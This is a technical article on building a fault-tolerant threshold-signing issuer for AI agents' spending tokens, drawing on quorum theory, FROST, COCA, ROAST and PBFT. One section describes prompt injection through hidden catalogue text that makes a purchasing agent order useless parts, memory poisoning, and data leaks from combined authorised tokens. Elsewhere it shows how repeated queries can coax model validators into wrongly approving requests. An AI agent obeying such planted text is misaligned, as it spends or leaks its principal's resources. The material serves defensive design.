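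With 4-of-5, two corrupted servers cannot get conflicting tokens signed, but they can stop the issuer by refusing to reply. Of the five settings, only 5-of-7 both keeps answering valid requests and avoids conflicting tokens when two servers are corrupted. With independent faults of the same kind, 5-of-7 would be unavailable for about 18 minutes a year.

### What signatures and timing change

The 3f + 1 bound is older than threshold signatures. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) asked how processors can agree on each other's values when some of them report false values. According to a note on the paper's online copy, people had generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty processor.

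Three servers are too few. Suppose that server 3, which keeps the budget record, is corrupted and reports $500 to server 1 but $0 to server 2. When servers 1 and 2 compare the figures they received, server 2 reports $0. Server 1 cannot determine whether server 3 sent different figures or server 2 is misreporting the one it received.

A fourth server resolves this. The three other servers now tell each other what figure they received from server 3, so each has three reports. If at least two of them agree, the server adopts that figure, and otherwise it records that there is none. If server 3 lies, the other three all hold the same reports and so reach the same result. If one of the others lies instead, each honest server still has two true reports out of three. Pease and colleagues extended the method to m faulty processors, using m + 1 rounds of messages, and proved that no method works with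 fewer than 3m + 1 processors. Their proof that the method works uses groups of more than (n + m)/2 processors, because any two such groups must share an honest member. This is the overlap condition for conflicting tokens, with m in place of f.

Signed messages can expose a server that sends conflicting reports. If server 3 has to sign its reports, server 2 can forward the signed figure of $0, and server 1 then has proof that server 3 sent two different figures. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) proved that with unforgeable signatures the honest participants can agree despite any number of traitors, provided that a participant can detect when a message is missing. In practice, this requires knowing how long a message can take.

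*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), shows separately how signatures and timing affect the number of servers needed for agreement. The table gives the number needed despite f faults. The right-hand column applies when the maximum message delay is unknown or holds only after some unknown time.

| Type of fault | Known maximum delay | Unknown or eventual maximum delay |
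|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Any number of faults | 2f + 1 |
| Corruption, signed messages | Any number of faults | 3f + 1 |
| Corruption, unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

Signatures do not change the bound in the right-hand column. A server that has received n − f replies must go ahead, because the other f servers may be corrupted and never answer. But the missing servers may instead be honest and slow, in which case f of the replies received may come from corrupted servers. A server that signs two contradictory statements leaves proof of its corruption, but the proof may reach the honest servers only after suppliers have accepted both tokens.

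An issuer on the internet belongs in the right-hand column, since a busy link or a paused virtual machine can delay a message beyond any limit its designers chose. Even with reliable timing, it would need 2f + 1 servers rather than "any number", because the results in the table cover only agreement among the servers. A verifier outside the group can check only the signature, so the threshold still has to lie between f + 1 and n − f.

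### Quorums for stored records

Issuers also store information, such as lists of revoked tokens. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) works out how many servers must take part in each write and each read so that a reader always finds the latest record, however long messages are delayed. The number depends on whether the record is signed.

A corrupted server cannot alter a signed record unnoticed, but it can ignore an update. Malkhi and Reiter give the example of a server that suppresses the revocation of a stolen key. A client reading the record therefore needs to reach at least one honest server that has the update. This takes n ≥ 3f + 1 servers and quorums of (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up, the same numbers as for conflicting tokens. With four servers, one of them corrupted, the writer stores the revocation on three and the reader asks three. At least two servers are in both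 groups and at least one of those is honest, so the reader receives the revocation and keeps it as the newest record with a valid signature.

For unsigned records, one honest server is not enough, because the reader cannot distinguish its answer from a lie. The reader therefore accepts a value only when f + 1 servers report it, so any two quorums must share at least f + 1 honest servers. This requires at least 4f + 1 servers and quorums of (n + 2f + 1)/2, rounded up. To tolerate one corrupted server, the issuer needs five servers and quorums of four. In that case, an operator can use one fewer server by having administrators sign each revocation before the servers store it.

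### Making the signature prove agreement

An operator can use these numbers in two ways. The simpler is to set k to a full quorum, such as 3-of-4. The signature on a token then proves that a quorum approved it and, if at most f servers are corrupted, that no conflicting token exists. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) uses this rule for decisions made by groups of AI agents. Its protocol collects approvals from 2f + 1 distinct signers and aborts if fewer arrive. The experiments simulate the signatures, but a production system is meant to use BLS or FROST.

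A high threshold prevents conflicts but does not determine which competing request succeeds. If two honest servers sign one $500 token and two sign the other, neither token reaches three signatures, and none of the four servers may sign both. The servers need a procedure for agreeing on one request before they sign.

The other way is to keep k = f + 1 and require every honest server to check that a quorum has approved the request before it uses its key share. With four servers, the key has a threshold of two. Each server first signs an approval of the request with its own separate key, and the coordinator collects three approvals. An honest server produces its partial signature only after checking them. A valid token needs partial signatures from at least two servers, at least one of which is honest and has checked the approvals. COCA, a certification authority that Zhou, Schneider and van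 Renesse (2002) built, combines a key of this kind with a Byzantine quorum system.

The approvals must not be partial signatures on the token. If they were, the coordinator could combine the first two into a valid token without waiting for the third.

FROST needs fewer servers to complete both of its rounds under a 2-of-4 threshold than under 3-of-4. Some schemes cannot use the higher threshold at all. The fast version of threshold ECDSA that multiplies two shared values needs replies from 2k − 1 servers, where k is the threshold. That is three servers under 2-of-4, but 3-of-4 would require five when only four exist.

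But the low threshold protects less against theft. Someone who copies two key shares can compute signatures on another machine, where nothing checks for approvals. Suppose each server has an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year. The chance that an intruder gets at least two of four shares is about 590 in a million, compared with 4 in a million for at least three. The full quorum seems the better default for an issuer whose signature scheme allows both thresholds.

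*Cassandra* (Xie, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for ordering transactions that uses both thresholds. Replicas hold shares of one key with threshold f + 1 and of another with threshold 2f + 1. Certificates under the lower threshold show that the data is available, but two of them can conflict. Only a certificate with at least n − f votes makes a transaction final. An issuer could similarly use a low-threshold key for tokens that permit reading and a high-threshold key for tokens that permit spending. Each verifier would then have to accept each key only for its own kind of token, which Microsoft's email service failed to do in 2023.

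### When servers fail together

The figure of 4 in a million for 3-of-4 comes from adding the chance that exactly three servers fall to the chance that all four do:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004.

The calculation assumes that break-ins are independent, but all four servers may run the same program. An intruder who exploits a flaw in that program gets every key share at once. If the chance of this happening that year is 1 in 1,000, it is about 250 times the risk already calculated. Moving from 3-of-4 to 5-of-7 would cut the risk from independent break-ins to about 2 in a billion, but the total would stay at about 1 in 1,000. For AI validators, He and Yu prove more generally that if a shared cause makes enough of them approve the same bad request, extra copies cannot reduce the risk below the probability of that cause.

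Servers may also share an administrator, an update system or a hosting company. Xie and colleagues describe an Amazon outage in which misrouted traffic and a surge of automatic recovery attempts left storage unavailable for extended periods. Five servers in that company's data centres could have failed together, even if each had a good record.

Malkhi and Reiter allow for such links by replacing the single number f with a list of groups of servers that might be corrupted together, such as those with the same administrator, location or software. For signed data, a suitable quorum system exists exactly when no three groups on the list cover all the servers. An issuer therefore needs at least four hosting companies to survive the corruption of any one of them. Five servers spread over three companies are not enough, whatever the threshold. A 5-of-7 issuer can survive the corruption of one company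 if no company hosts more than two servers, for example with two servers at each of three companies and one at a fourth. Three companies are enough if the issuer only has to survive outages. For example, a 3-of-5 issuer with servers split two, two and one keeps working when any one company has an outage.

Servers that use a language model to judge requests can also make the same mistake as each other. He and Yu describe a request to give a read-only service account write access to a live system. Several validators, none controlled by an intruder, receive the same evidence, follow the protocol and approve the request, although the change breaks a security boundary. If up to e honest validators can make the same mistake, the threshold must exceed f + e.

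With seven validators, one of them corrupted, the overlap condition already requires a threshold of five. That is also enough to stop an invalid request that three honest validators approve by mistake, since they and the corrupted one supply only four signatures. If four honest validators could make the same mistake, the threshold must rise to six. The corrupted validator might withhold its signature, so all six honest validators must then approve every valid request, and a single crash or wrong refusal among them blocks it.

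### Diversity and its price

The obvious remedy is to run different programs on the servers. Suppose a 3-of-4 issuer runs one program on two servers and an independently written program on the other two, and each program has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of having a flaw that an intruder exploits. A flaw in one program now gives the intruder only two of the three shares needed to forge a token. The intruder can get the third through a flaw in the second program or by breaking into one of the other two servers, each of which has a 1% chance of being broken into. If these events are independent, the total chance of forgery falls from about 1,000 in a million to about 45 in a million.

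The same arrangement is worse in another respect, because it gives intruders two programs to attack. This roughly doubles the chance that at least one program has an exploited flaw, to 2 in 1,000. An intruder who exploits a flaw in either program controls two servers, which is enough to stop the issuer or get conflicting tokens signed. Preventing any single flaw from having these effects would take four different programs, one for each server.

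Independently written programs also share mistakes. He and Yu recall an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which challenged the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. Two teams may misread the same sentence of a specification or use the same cryptographic library. If one flaw in ten affects both programs in the example, the risk of forgery rises from 45 to about 140 in a million, most of it from the shared flaws. The gain from diversity is still large, but much smaller than it would be if the flaws were independent.

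For language models, He and Yu therefore want operators to measure how often validators approve the same bad request, rather than count how many different suppliers they use. They suggest repeating the measurement every 30 days and whenever a model changes. But rare joint failures are hard to measure, because a test with 1,000 bad requests will often miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 requests.

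Different programs must still sign exactly the same message, or their partial signatures will not combine. Lamport and colleagues noted that two honest processors may read a clock just as it advances and get different times. If each signing server set the token's expiry from its own clock, one might sign 14:10:00 and another 14:10:01, so one machine has to propose the complete token, including the expiry time, and the others have to check that it is acceptable. The programs must also interpret the rules the same way. If one reads a limit of $500 as including tax and the other does not, valid requests will fail whenever the coordinator needs both signatures.

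The operator also pays for a second development team, a second set of security fixes and staff who understand both programs. Independent administrators cost more and take longer to coordinate in an emergency. Separate hosting companies usually mean longer network delays, which FROST incurs twice because it has two rounds. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) proposes reserving servers that withstand corruption for agents with high privileges.

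For a small operator, separate administrators are probably a better first step than a second program. With one administrator per server in a 3-of-4 issuer, a single stolen password exposes one share instead of four. Updating one server at a time, with a pause and a different person's approval before the next, also limits the damage from a malicious update if someone notices it during the pause. Staggering updates does not help against a flaw that has been in the program since the first version.

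## Handling a request when some servers lie or stop answering

Suppose the company runs a 3-of-4 issuer with a different administrator for each server, and its purchasing agent asks permission to spend $500 on printer parts. The request reaches a coordinator, which may be one of the four servers. The coordinator forwards it to the signing servers and needs three partial signatures to make a valid token. An intruder may control any one server, including the one that coordinates.

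### What each server checks

A signing server must be able to decide without trusting the coordinator, so it needs the agent's original request, signed with the agent's key, rather than the coordinator's summary. The server checks that the signature matches the public key on file for purchasing-agent-17 and that the request is recent and not a copy of an earlier one. It then checks that the company's rules allow this agent to spend $500 at this supplier and that the token will expire within ten minutes.

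Each server must also check the exact bytes it is signing. If the coordinator sends only a hash of the token, it can show the servers a $500 request and have them sign a $5,000 token. Sending the full token does not rule out this kind of mismatch, because programs that read JSON, the text format inside a JWT, handle duplicate fields differently. If a token contains a $500 scope followed by a $5,000 scope, a server that uses the first will approve it, and a supplier whose software uses the last will accept an order for $5,000.

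A safer method is for each server to build the token itself from the agent's request, using fixed rules, and sign only that token. This works if the request contains everything needed to build the token. For example, the agent can include the time in its request. Each server then checks that this time is within, say, 30 seconds of its own clock, and sets the token to expire ten minutes after the time in the request. All honest servers then produce the same bytes, even though their clocks differ slightly.

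The FROST standard (Connolly and colleagues) requires each server to check that its own number and commitments appear in the coordinator's list, but leaves checks on the message's meaning to the application. *Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025), which describes a service that adds threshold signing to other systems, also makes the application responsible for valid inputs. In its intended deployment, each machine runs a copy of the application next to its signing program, which can be set to accept requests only from that copy. In a token issuer built this way, the coordinator can reach a key share only through the policy check on the same machine as the share.

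If the servers sign whatever the coordinator sends without checking it, whoever controls the coordinator can get any token signed, so requiring three partial signatures is no safer than requiring one. With the earlier 1% chance that an intruder breaks into a given machine in a year, the chance of forgery is about 4 in a million if the servers check requests independently. If they sign blindly and the coordinator is fixed, the chance is 1%, the same as for a single machine that holds the whole key. If they sign blindly and any of the four may coordinate, it is almost 4%, because breaking into any one of them is enough.

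Shared inputs can reintroduce a single point of failure. If all four servers fetch the agent's public key from one central directory, an intruder who controls the directory can register a false key and send requests in the agent's name. If they all rely on one policy service to approve requests, that service alone makes the decision. Each server therefore needs its own copy of the rules and the agents' keys, and should accept changes only when several administrators have signed them.

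### One answer from every server

If one of the four servers is corrupted and stays silent, the three honest ones must all give the same answer, or a valid request fails. Barbaraci and colleagues make a similar assumption for the blockchains they consider, where every node runs the same deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input.

Ordinary rules can fail this test too. During a policy update, two servers may apply the old limit and two the new one, so a request that only the new limit allows gets two approvals. Operators can avoid this by requiring each request to include a policy version and keeping both versions on every server during the update. Rules that depend on past events, such as AgentCap's minimum trust score of 0.8, are harder to handle. A server that missed one refusal may calculate 0.82 while the others calculate 0.78, so the servers must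 process events in an agreed order.

Language models make the problem much worse. Their outputs vary between runs on identical inputs because of random sampling, whereas a blockchain must compute the same result everywhere (Algithami, 2026, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*). Suppose each signing server uses a model to judge requests, and each model independently refuses one valid request in twenty by mistake. About 1.4% of valid requests then fail when all four servers are working, compared with about 14% when one is silent.

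Random answers also help an attacker, who can ask again after a refusal. Suppose each model wrongly approves a certain bad request one time in twenty. An intruder who controls one server and the coordinator needs two of the three honest servers to approve it, which happens in about 0.7% of attempts. After twenty attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 14%. Threshold BLS can raise this to about 71%, because partial signatures on the same bytes remain usable. For example, the coordinator can keep server 1's approval from the third attempt and add server 2's from the eleventh. A server can prevent this by storing its first answer to each request and repeating it, although an attacker can still reword the request and try again.

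Turning off random sampling would make the model's answers more consistent but not more correct, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

An operator who wants a model's judgement can get it once, before the servers decide. The machine that runs the model signs the verdict and attaches it to the request. Every signing server then applies a fixed rule, such as "reject purchases over $200 unless a favourable verdict is attached", so all honest servers evaluate the same evidence. An intruder on the model's machine can issue false verdicts but cannot override the other rules. The verdict could go in a Policy Decision Record, a standard format Algithami proposes for documenting how a system applied its policy.

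### A permitted request from a hijacked agent

None of these checks can establish why an agent made a request. Suppose the supplier's catalogue contains hidden instructions that lead the purchasing agent to order $500 worth of useless parts. The agent signs the request with its real key, the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit. All four servers apply the rules correctly and approve the request, and adding more servers would not change the result.

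Narrower rules, such as a list of the parts the agent may buy, reduce the damage. But Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that actions that are each authorised can cause harm in combination. An agent with two properly issued tokens, one to read a customer list and another to send email outside the company, can leak the list. Chu also describes attackers who plant text in an agent's long-term memory that takes effect weeks later, in an unrelated task, so there may be nothing unusual to notice around the time the agent asks for a token.

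AgentCap's rule against recipients named only in untrusted text addresses some of these attacks. But a signing server has no direct access to what the agent has read, so it has to rely on a report from software close to the agent. If an intruder controls that software, every signing server receives the same false report.

### COCA

Zhou and colleagues built and measured COCA (Cornell OnLine Certification Authority), a service that handles most of the other problems. COCA issues certificates, which are signed statements that link a name to a public key. A client can ask for the current certificate for a name (a query) or replace it with a new one (an update). Certificates usually stay valid much longer than agents' tokens, but the work of checking and signing them is similar.

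COCA has 3f + 1 servers, of which up to f may be corrupted. Signing requires partial signatures from f + 1 servers, and a quorum is 2f + 1 servers. In the four-server version that Zhou and colleagues tested, signing requires two partial signatures and a quorum is three servers. COCA also replaces its key shares periodically, so an intruder has to collect two shares within one period.

COCA is designed for a network where messages may take any length of time and attackers may read, alter, delay or repeat them. It assumes only that a message gets through eventually if the sender keeps trying, so senders repeat each message until they receive a signed acknowledgement. An attacker who slows the network can delay COCA but cannot make it give a wrong answer. Because message delays have no limit, COCA guarantees only that it will answer eventually, not within a set time.

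Clients know the service's public key but not the keys of individual servers, which lets the operator replace a server's key without telling every client. It also means that a client cannot tell whether three messages really come from three servers. COCA therefore has a server act as the client's delegate. The client sends its request to f + 1 servers, two in this case, so at least one delegate is honest. For an update, the delegate works as follows:

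1. It writes the new certificate and sends it to all the servers with the client's signed request. Each server checks the request and returns a partial signature.
2. It combines two valid partial signatures and sends the signed certificate to all the servers.
3. Each server stores the certificate if it has a higher serial number than the one already there, and returns a signed acknowledgement.
4. When the delegate has acknowledgements from a quorum of three, it asks the servers to sign a reply saying that the update is complete, and sends this reply to the client.

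To answer a query, the delegate collects stored certificates from three servers, picks the one with the highest serial number and has the servers sign a reply containing it.

A corrupted delegate could try to have the servers sign an outdated certificate. To prevent this, every message from a delegate carries a transcript of the signed messages that led to it, including the client's request. Zhou and colleagues call these self-verifying messages, because the recipient can check them without trusting the sender. A delegate that answers a query must show signed replies from three servers. At least one of them is honest and took part in the last completed update, so the transcript contains the newer certificate, and honest servers refuse to sign the old one. A server that receives an invalid transcript ignores the sender until someone repairs it.

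A dishonest client might contact only one delegate, which could begin the work and then stop. But every message contains the original request, so any server that receives a message can take over as a delegate. In the prototype, servers take over only after a timeout and clients start with a single delegate, so the servers normally duplicate little work. If a timeout is too short, the servers do unnecessary work but the result is still correct.

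Two delegates that process the same request must not create two different certificates. COCA builds the new certificate's serial number from a hash of the request and a version number one higher than the old certificate's, so both delegates produce the same serial number and certificate. If two different requests replace the same old certificate, the new certificates have the same version number but different hashes, and the one with the larger hash takes precedence. Servers can apply this rule without exchanging messages, but the certificate that takes precedence may not come from the later request.

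A token issuer can copy much of COCA's design. If the token's identifier is a hash of the agent's request, several coordinators can work on the same request and still produce only one token. But COCA's rule for serial numbers would not prevent overspending. COCA signs both competing certificates and decides afterwards which is current, whereas two signed tokens for the last $500 of a budget can both reach suppliers before anyone compares them.

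### COCA's speed

Zhou and colleagues measured the average time for each operation over 100 runs, with four servers and no attack:

| Operation | Local network | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 629 ms | 2,270 ms |
| Update | 1,109 ms | 3,710 ms |

The internet servers were in Tromsø in Norway, San Diego, Ithaca and Hanover, New Hampshire.

COCA was tested on hardware that is now more than twenty years old. The processors on the local network ran at 450 megahertz and took about 200 milliseconds to make one partial RSA signature. Partial signatures accounted for 64% of the time for a query and 73% for an update. Bacho and colleagues' threshold BLS makes a partial signature in less than a millisecond on a modern machine. COCA's 1,024-bit RSA keys are also too short for use today.

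The number of messages has not changed, and it now probably matters more than the computing. A query takes six sequential message delays and an update takes eight. If each message takes 40 milliseconds, that is 240 and 320 milliseconds before any computation. A token that conflicts with no other can skip the storage steps. With threshold BLS, it then needs only four message delays, or 160 milliseconds: from the agent to the coordinator, from the coordinator to the servers, back to the coordinator, and back to the agent. FROST adds two delays unless the servers have sent their commitments in advance.

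Zhou and colleagues also deliberately slowed down one of the four servers. At first, operations took longer as the delay grew, because the other servers waited for the slow one. Beyond a certain delay, they went on without it, and operations became faster again. A moderately slow server can therefore delay operations more than one that has stopped, and an alarm that only detects stopped servers will miss it.

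### Floods of requests

Answering a request takes more work than sending one, so an attacker can try to stop an issuer by sending it too many requests. The attacker might be an agent in a faulty loop that requests the same permission hundreds of times a minute.

In COCA, clients sign their requests, so servers can discard forged ones before doing any heavy computation. A client with a valid key can still flood the servers with requests. Zhou and colleagues tested such a client alongside an honest one. When both shared a queue with room for ten requests, the honest client got no service once the attacker sent more than ten requests per second. When each client had its own queue and servers took requests from the queues in turn, the honest client's delay roughly doubled and then stayed level as the attacker sent requests faster. The experiment stopped at 100 requests per second, where checking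 signatures began to use up the servers' capacity.

Separate queues work only if the attacker has few identities. One user can start thousands of agents, each with its own key, and would take nearly all the servers' time if every agent had its own queue. Zhou and colleagues suggest grouping clients from the same organisation in one queue. This seems better for agents than a queue each, although a runaway agent can then block other agents from the same company. A second set of queues within each company would help. None of this stops an attack that fills the network links before requests reach the servers.

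Repeated requests need different treatment, because honest clients also resend theirs when a message gets lost. COCA's servers store their reply to each client's latest request and resend it instead of recalculating it. They also store partial signatures for work in progress. When a simulated corrupted server sent old messages over and over, the delay for other requests hardly changed until the rate reached 100 messages per second. Without the stored results, about three messages per second slowed queries and updates substantially. To limit storage, COCA allows each client only one request at a time, which would delay an agent that calls several tools in parallel.

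### Bad partial signatures

A corrupted server that receives the $500 request can return a random number instead of a partial signature. The coordinator combines that number with two valid partial signatures and gets a signature that verifiers would reject.

COCA's remedy is to try other combinations. With three replies, of which one may be bad, the delegate has to try at most three pairs. This becomes impractical in large groups. With 31 servers, ten of them corrupted, there could be 352,716 combinations to try. Checking each partial signature separately takes at most one test per reply. Threshold BLS and RSA come with such a test. In FROST, the coordinator checks that

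g^zᵢ = Dᵢ × Eᵢ^ρᵢ × Pᵢ^(λᵢc),

where Pᵢ = g^sᵢ is the public key for server i's share. The exponents on the right add up to the formula for an honest reply. Take server 3 from the toy example modulo 17, with key share 2 and weight 1. If its nonces are 2 and 3, its binding factor is 4 and the challenge is 5, the correct reply is 2 + 12 + 10 = 24, or 7. If the server sends 9 instead, the left side is g^9 and the right side is g^7, so the coordinator rejects it.

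Connolly and colleagues recommend checking the combined signature first and the separate replies only if that check fails, which saves work as long as most servers are honest. When a signing attempt fails, the separate checks identify the server responsible, a property cryptographers call identifiable abort.

The coordinator also needs evidence that others can check, because a corrupted coordinator could falsely accuse an honest server. It could make a correct reply fail the check by altering the reply, or by sending that server a different list of commitments from the one the other servers received. Each server can protect itself by using its own separate key to sign its reply together with the message and the list it received. Anyone can then repeat the check, as with COCA's transcripts.

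Connolly and colleagues suggest excluding the server from future signing once the operator has this evidence. A 3-of-4 issuer then needs all three remaining servers to sign each token, so the operator has to repair or replace the fourth soon.

A silent server leaves no such evidence, and it may be honest but slow. Zhou and colleagues point out that Rampart, an earlier system, removed unresponsive servers from the group after a timeout, so an attacker could get an honest server removed just by delaying its messages.

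### Servers that stall

With threshold BLS or RSA, the coordinator asks all four servers and uses the first three valid replies, so a silent server hardly matters. In FROST, each partial signature works only with one specific group of servers. If the coordinator chooses servers 1, 2 and 4, and server 4 sends its commitments but never its partial signature, server 3 cannot take its place. *ROAST*, a blog post by Ruffing, Jin and Nick, compares this to a council that writes each bill on paper watermarked for the exact members who will sign it, and needs new paper if one of them leaves before signing.

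The coordinator could wait for a fixed time and then try another group, but a short timeout abandons slow honest servers and a long one delays every token that involves server 4. *ROAST* (Ruffing, Ronge and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that needs no timeout. It works with any two-round scheme that has identifiable abort, can prepare its first round before the message is known, and stays secure when many sessions run at once. FROST meets all three conditions.

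The coordinator keeps a list of free servers and adds each server once it has sent commitments. Whenever k servers are free, the coordinator starts a session with them and takes them off the list. Each server sends fresh commitments along with its partial signature, and the coordinator puts the server back on the list if the partial signature is valid. Unfinished sessions stay open in case the missing replies arrive.

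For the 3-of-4 issuer, suppose server 4 is corrupted and the coordinator has started a session with servers 1, 2 and 4. Once servers 1 and 2 reply, they and server 3 are free, so the coordinator immediately starts a second session with those three. Server 4 cannot disrupt this session because it has not yet replied in the first one. All three members are honest, so the second session produces the token. The worst case is therefore two sessions.

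In general, each server can hold up only one session at a time. If n − k servers stall, they hold up at most n − k sessions, so one of the first n − k + 1 must succeed, as Ruffing explains in *ROAST*, a conference talk. This assumes that k honest servers are willing to sign and that their messages eventually arrive. The alternative without a timeout is to start a session for every possible group of k servers:

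| Setting | Sessions if the coordinator tries every group | Most sessions with ROAST |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 21 | 3 |
| 11-of-15 | 1,365 | 5 |
| 67-of-100 | about 3 × 10²⁶ | 34 |

With four servers, an operator could reasonably run all four sessions at once. Each server would make three partial signatures instead of one, but a stalled server would cause no extra delay, because one of the four groups excludes it. ROAST is worth its added complexity when there are more servers.

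*ROAST in Rust* (Schacher, 2024) tested ROAST in Thetacrypt with seven servers, any five of which could sign. With all servers in one region, signing took 62 milliseconds on average when all were honest and 96 milliseconds when two disrupted it. The disrupted runs needed about two sessions on average and never more than three, which matches the limit in the table. The disruptive servers followed a fixed script and did not coordinate. Ruffing reports a harder test with a coordinator in San Francisco and 100 signers in Frankfurt, of which 67 had to sign. When the other 33 worked together to spoil as many sessions as possible, signing took about 7 seconds.

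ROAST still needs a working coordinator. Ruffing suggests the same remedy as COCA's delegates, with n − k + 1 servers each acting as coordinator for the same request. At most n − k servers can be dishonest, so at least one coordinator is honest and its run succeeds. The 3-of-4 issuer needs two coordinators and at most four sessions in total.

Retrying a signing request can leave the agent with two valid tokens for $500 each. This can happen if the coordinator sets a new expiry time for its second attempt and the stalled server then completes the first. Every attempt must therefore sign exactly the same bytes. Even then, two completed FROST sessions produce different valid signatures on the same token, because each session uses new nonces. A supplier that recognises used tokens by a hash of the whole text, including the signature, would accept both copies, so it should check the token's identifier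 instead.

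## Grants that depend on shared records: budgets, one-use permissions and revocation

Requests to read a public price list never conflict, so the signing servers can check each one against fixed rules without agreeing on an order. But whether they can approve a request to spend from a budget depends on earlier grants. The same is true of a one-use permission, such as approval to delete a database once, which is in effect a budget of one.

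*The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual test for whether order matters. Two operations commute if, from any starting state, swapping them changes neither the final state nor either response. For example, two requests to read the price list commute, but two requests for $100 from the same budget do not. Their order makes no difference when $500 is left, but when only $100 is left, whichever request comes first succeeds and the other fails.

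### Two requests for the last $500

A 3-of-4 issuer can get stuck when two requests compete for the last $500 in a budget. For example, servers 1 and 2 might sign a token for printer parts while servers 3 and 4 sign one for paper. Neither token then has the three signatures it needs, so the budget is not overspent, but the agent cannot spend the remaining $500.

Letting a server that has signed one token switch to the other would break the tie but could release both tokens. Suppose server 4 is corrupted and has secretly signed the parts token too. An intruder who also controls the coordinator now has three partial signatures for parts, but reports a tie. If server 1 then switches to paper, the paper token also has three, from servers 1, 3 and 4, and the agent can spend $1,000. A fixed preference, such as for the request with the smaller hash, does not solve the problem either, because a request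 with a smaller hash may arrive after a server has signed another.

The servers therefore have to agree on the order of requests before any of them uses its key share. The standard method is state machine replication, in which every server starts with the same records and applies the same requests in the same order, using rules that always give the same result. If all honest servers put the parts request first, they all sign the parts token and refuse the paper one. This requires a way to agree on the order even when one server is corrupted, possibly the one that proposes the order.

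### PBFT

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, describe a protocol for this, known as PBFT. It uses 3f + 1 servers, of which up to f may be corrupted. One server is the leader for a period called a view, and the role passes to the next server in a fixed rotation when the view changes. With four servers, a request goes through these steps:

1. **Pre-prepare.** The leader gives the request the next sequence number, say 41, and sends its proposal to the others. A server accepts if the signatures are valid and it has not accepted a different request as number 41 in this view.
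2. **Prepare.** Each server that accepts the proposal tells all the others. The request is "prepared" at a server that has the leader's proposal and matching prepare messages from two non-leaders, which may include itself.
3. **Commit.** A server at which the request is prepared sends a commit message to all the others. It treats the request's position as final once it has three matching commit messages, including its own.
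4. **Execute.** The server waits until it has executed every lower number, then applies the request. For a token, it deducts $500 from its copy of the budget and makes its partial signature.

The prepare step stops two requests from getting the same number in one view. Suppose a corrupted leader, server 1, proposes the parts request as number 41 to server 2 and the paper request as number 41 to servers 3 and 4. The paper request can become prepared because the leader and servers 3 and 4 support it, while the parts request has support from only the leader and server 2.

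The commit step matters when the leader changes. Suppose servers acted as soon as a request was prepared, and only server 3 had received enough messages to deduct $500 for paper. If the leader then failed and server 3's messages were delayed, the next leader might receive messages only from the other servers and assign number 41 to the parts request. Waiting for three commit messages prevents this, because they show that at least two honest servers have prepared the request, and any three of the four servers include at least one of those two.

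PBFT relies on timers to replace a failed leader. An agent that gets no answer sends its request to every server, and each server runs a timer while it waits to execute a request. If the timer runs out, the server stops taking part in the current view and sends the others a view-change message. The message includes proof of every request the server has prepared since its last checkpoint, which is a saved state that three servers have confirmed. The next leader needs view-change messages from three servers, including itself. It must then propose the proven requests again under their old numbers and fill any gaps in the numbering with requests that do nothing.

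The new leader also forwards the view-change messages, so the other servers can repeat its calculation and reject it if it has dropped a request. The servers run the protocol steps again for the old sequence numbers but do not execute any request twice, so they do not deduct another $500 from the budget. A single corrupted server cannot force a view change unless it is the leader, and because leadership rotates, corrupted servers can lead at most f views in a row.

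Some rules depend on the time of a request as well as its order. If a daily budget resets at midnight, servers that consult their own clocks may disagree about a request that arrives then. In PBFT the leader can propose a time along with the request, and the others check it by a fixed rule. A corrupted leader might still propose a time just after midnight to release the next day's budget early. Castro and Liskov describe a safer variant in which the leader first collects signed values, here clock readings, from 2f + 1 servers, and all servers use the median. With three readings, one corrupted server cannot push the median outside the range of the honest servers' readings.

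Castro and Liskov built a file server on PBFT that ran only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated file server. Their software did not yet include leader replacement, so the figure applies only to normal operation.

### What HotStuff changed

In PBFT, the servers send one another 2n(n − 1) messages for each request, and changing the leader adds large proofs. *HotStuff* (2018) reduces this communication to an amount proportional to n, even when the leader changes. Servers send their votes only to the leader, which combines them into one threshold signature and sends that to all of them. In exchange, HotStuff needs an additional round of voting, as *Fast-HotStuff* (2020) points out.

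HotStuff also lets a new leader continue as soon as it has enough replies. Tendermint, another protocol designed to make leader changes more efficient, requires a wait after each change, according to *HotStuff-2 vs. HotStuff* (2024). Quick changes matter more in HotStuff than in PBFT because HotStuff changes leader for every decision, while PBFT keeps its leader until something goes wrong, as the survey *Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022) explains.

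The table counts messages between servers for one request with an honest leader.

| | PBFT | HotStuff |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with 4 servers | 24 | 21 |
| Messages with 100 servers | 19,800 | 693 |
| Message delays in sequence | 3 | 7 |

If each message takes 40 milliseconds, the servers need 120 milliseconds to settle the order with PBFT and 280 with HotStuff. For an issuer with four servers, HotStuff would save three messages but take more than twice as long, so PBFT seems the better fit. HotStuff was designed for blockchains, and its developers tested it with more than a hundred servers.

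### Why no issuer can promise an answer

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1982) proves that if messages can take any length of time, every protocol for agreeing on one of two values may run forever, even if only one participant is faulty. The report is usually cited in its 1985 journal version.

The proof starts with participants who could still agree on either value. At some point one message would decide the outcome, but the network can delay it. The other participants cannot wait for it indefinitely, because the sender may have crashed. Fischer and colleagues showed that such delays can keep both outcomes possible forever, even though every message eventually arrives.

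For a token issuer on such a network, no fixed procedure can guarantee both that honest servers never disagree about the last $500 and that the agent always gets an answer. The exact pattern of delays needed to break one of these guarantees is very unlikely to arise by accident, but an attacker who controls the network could try to create it.

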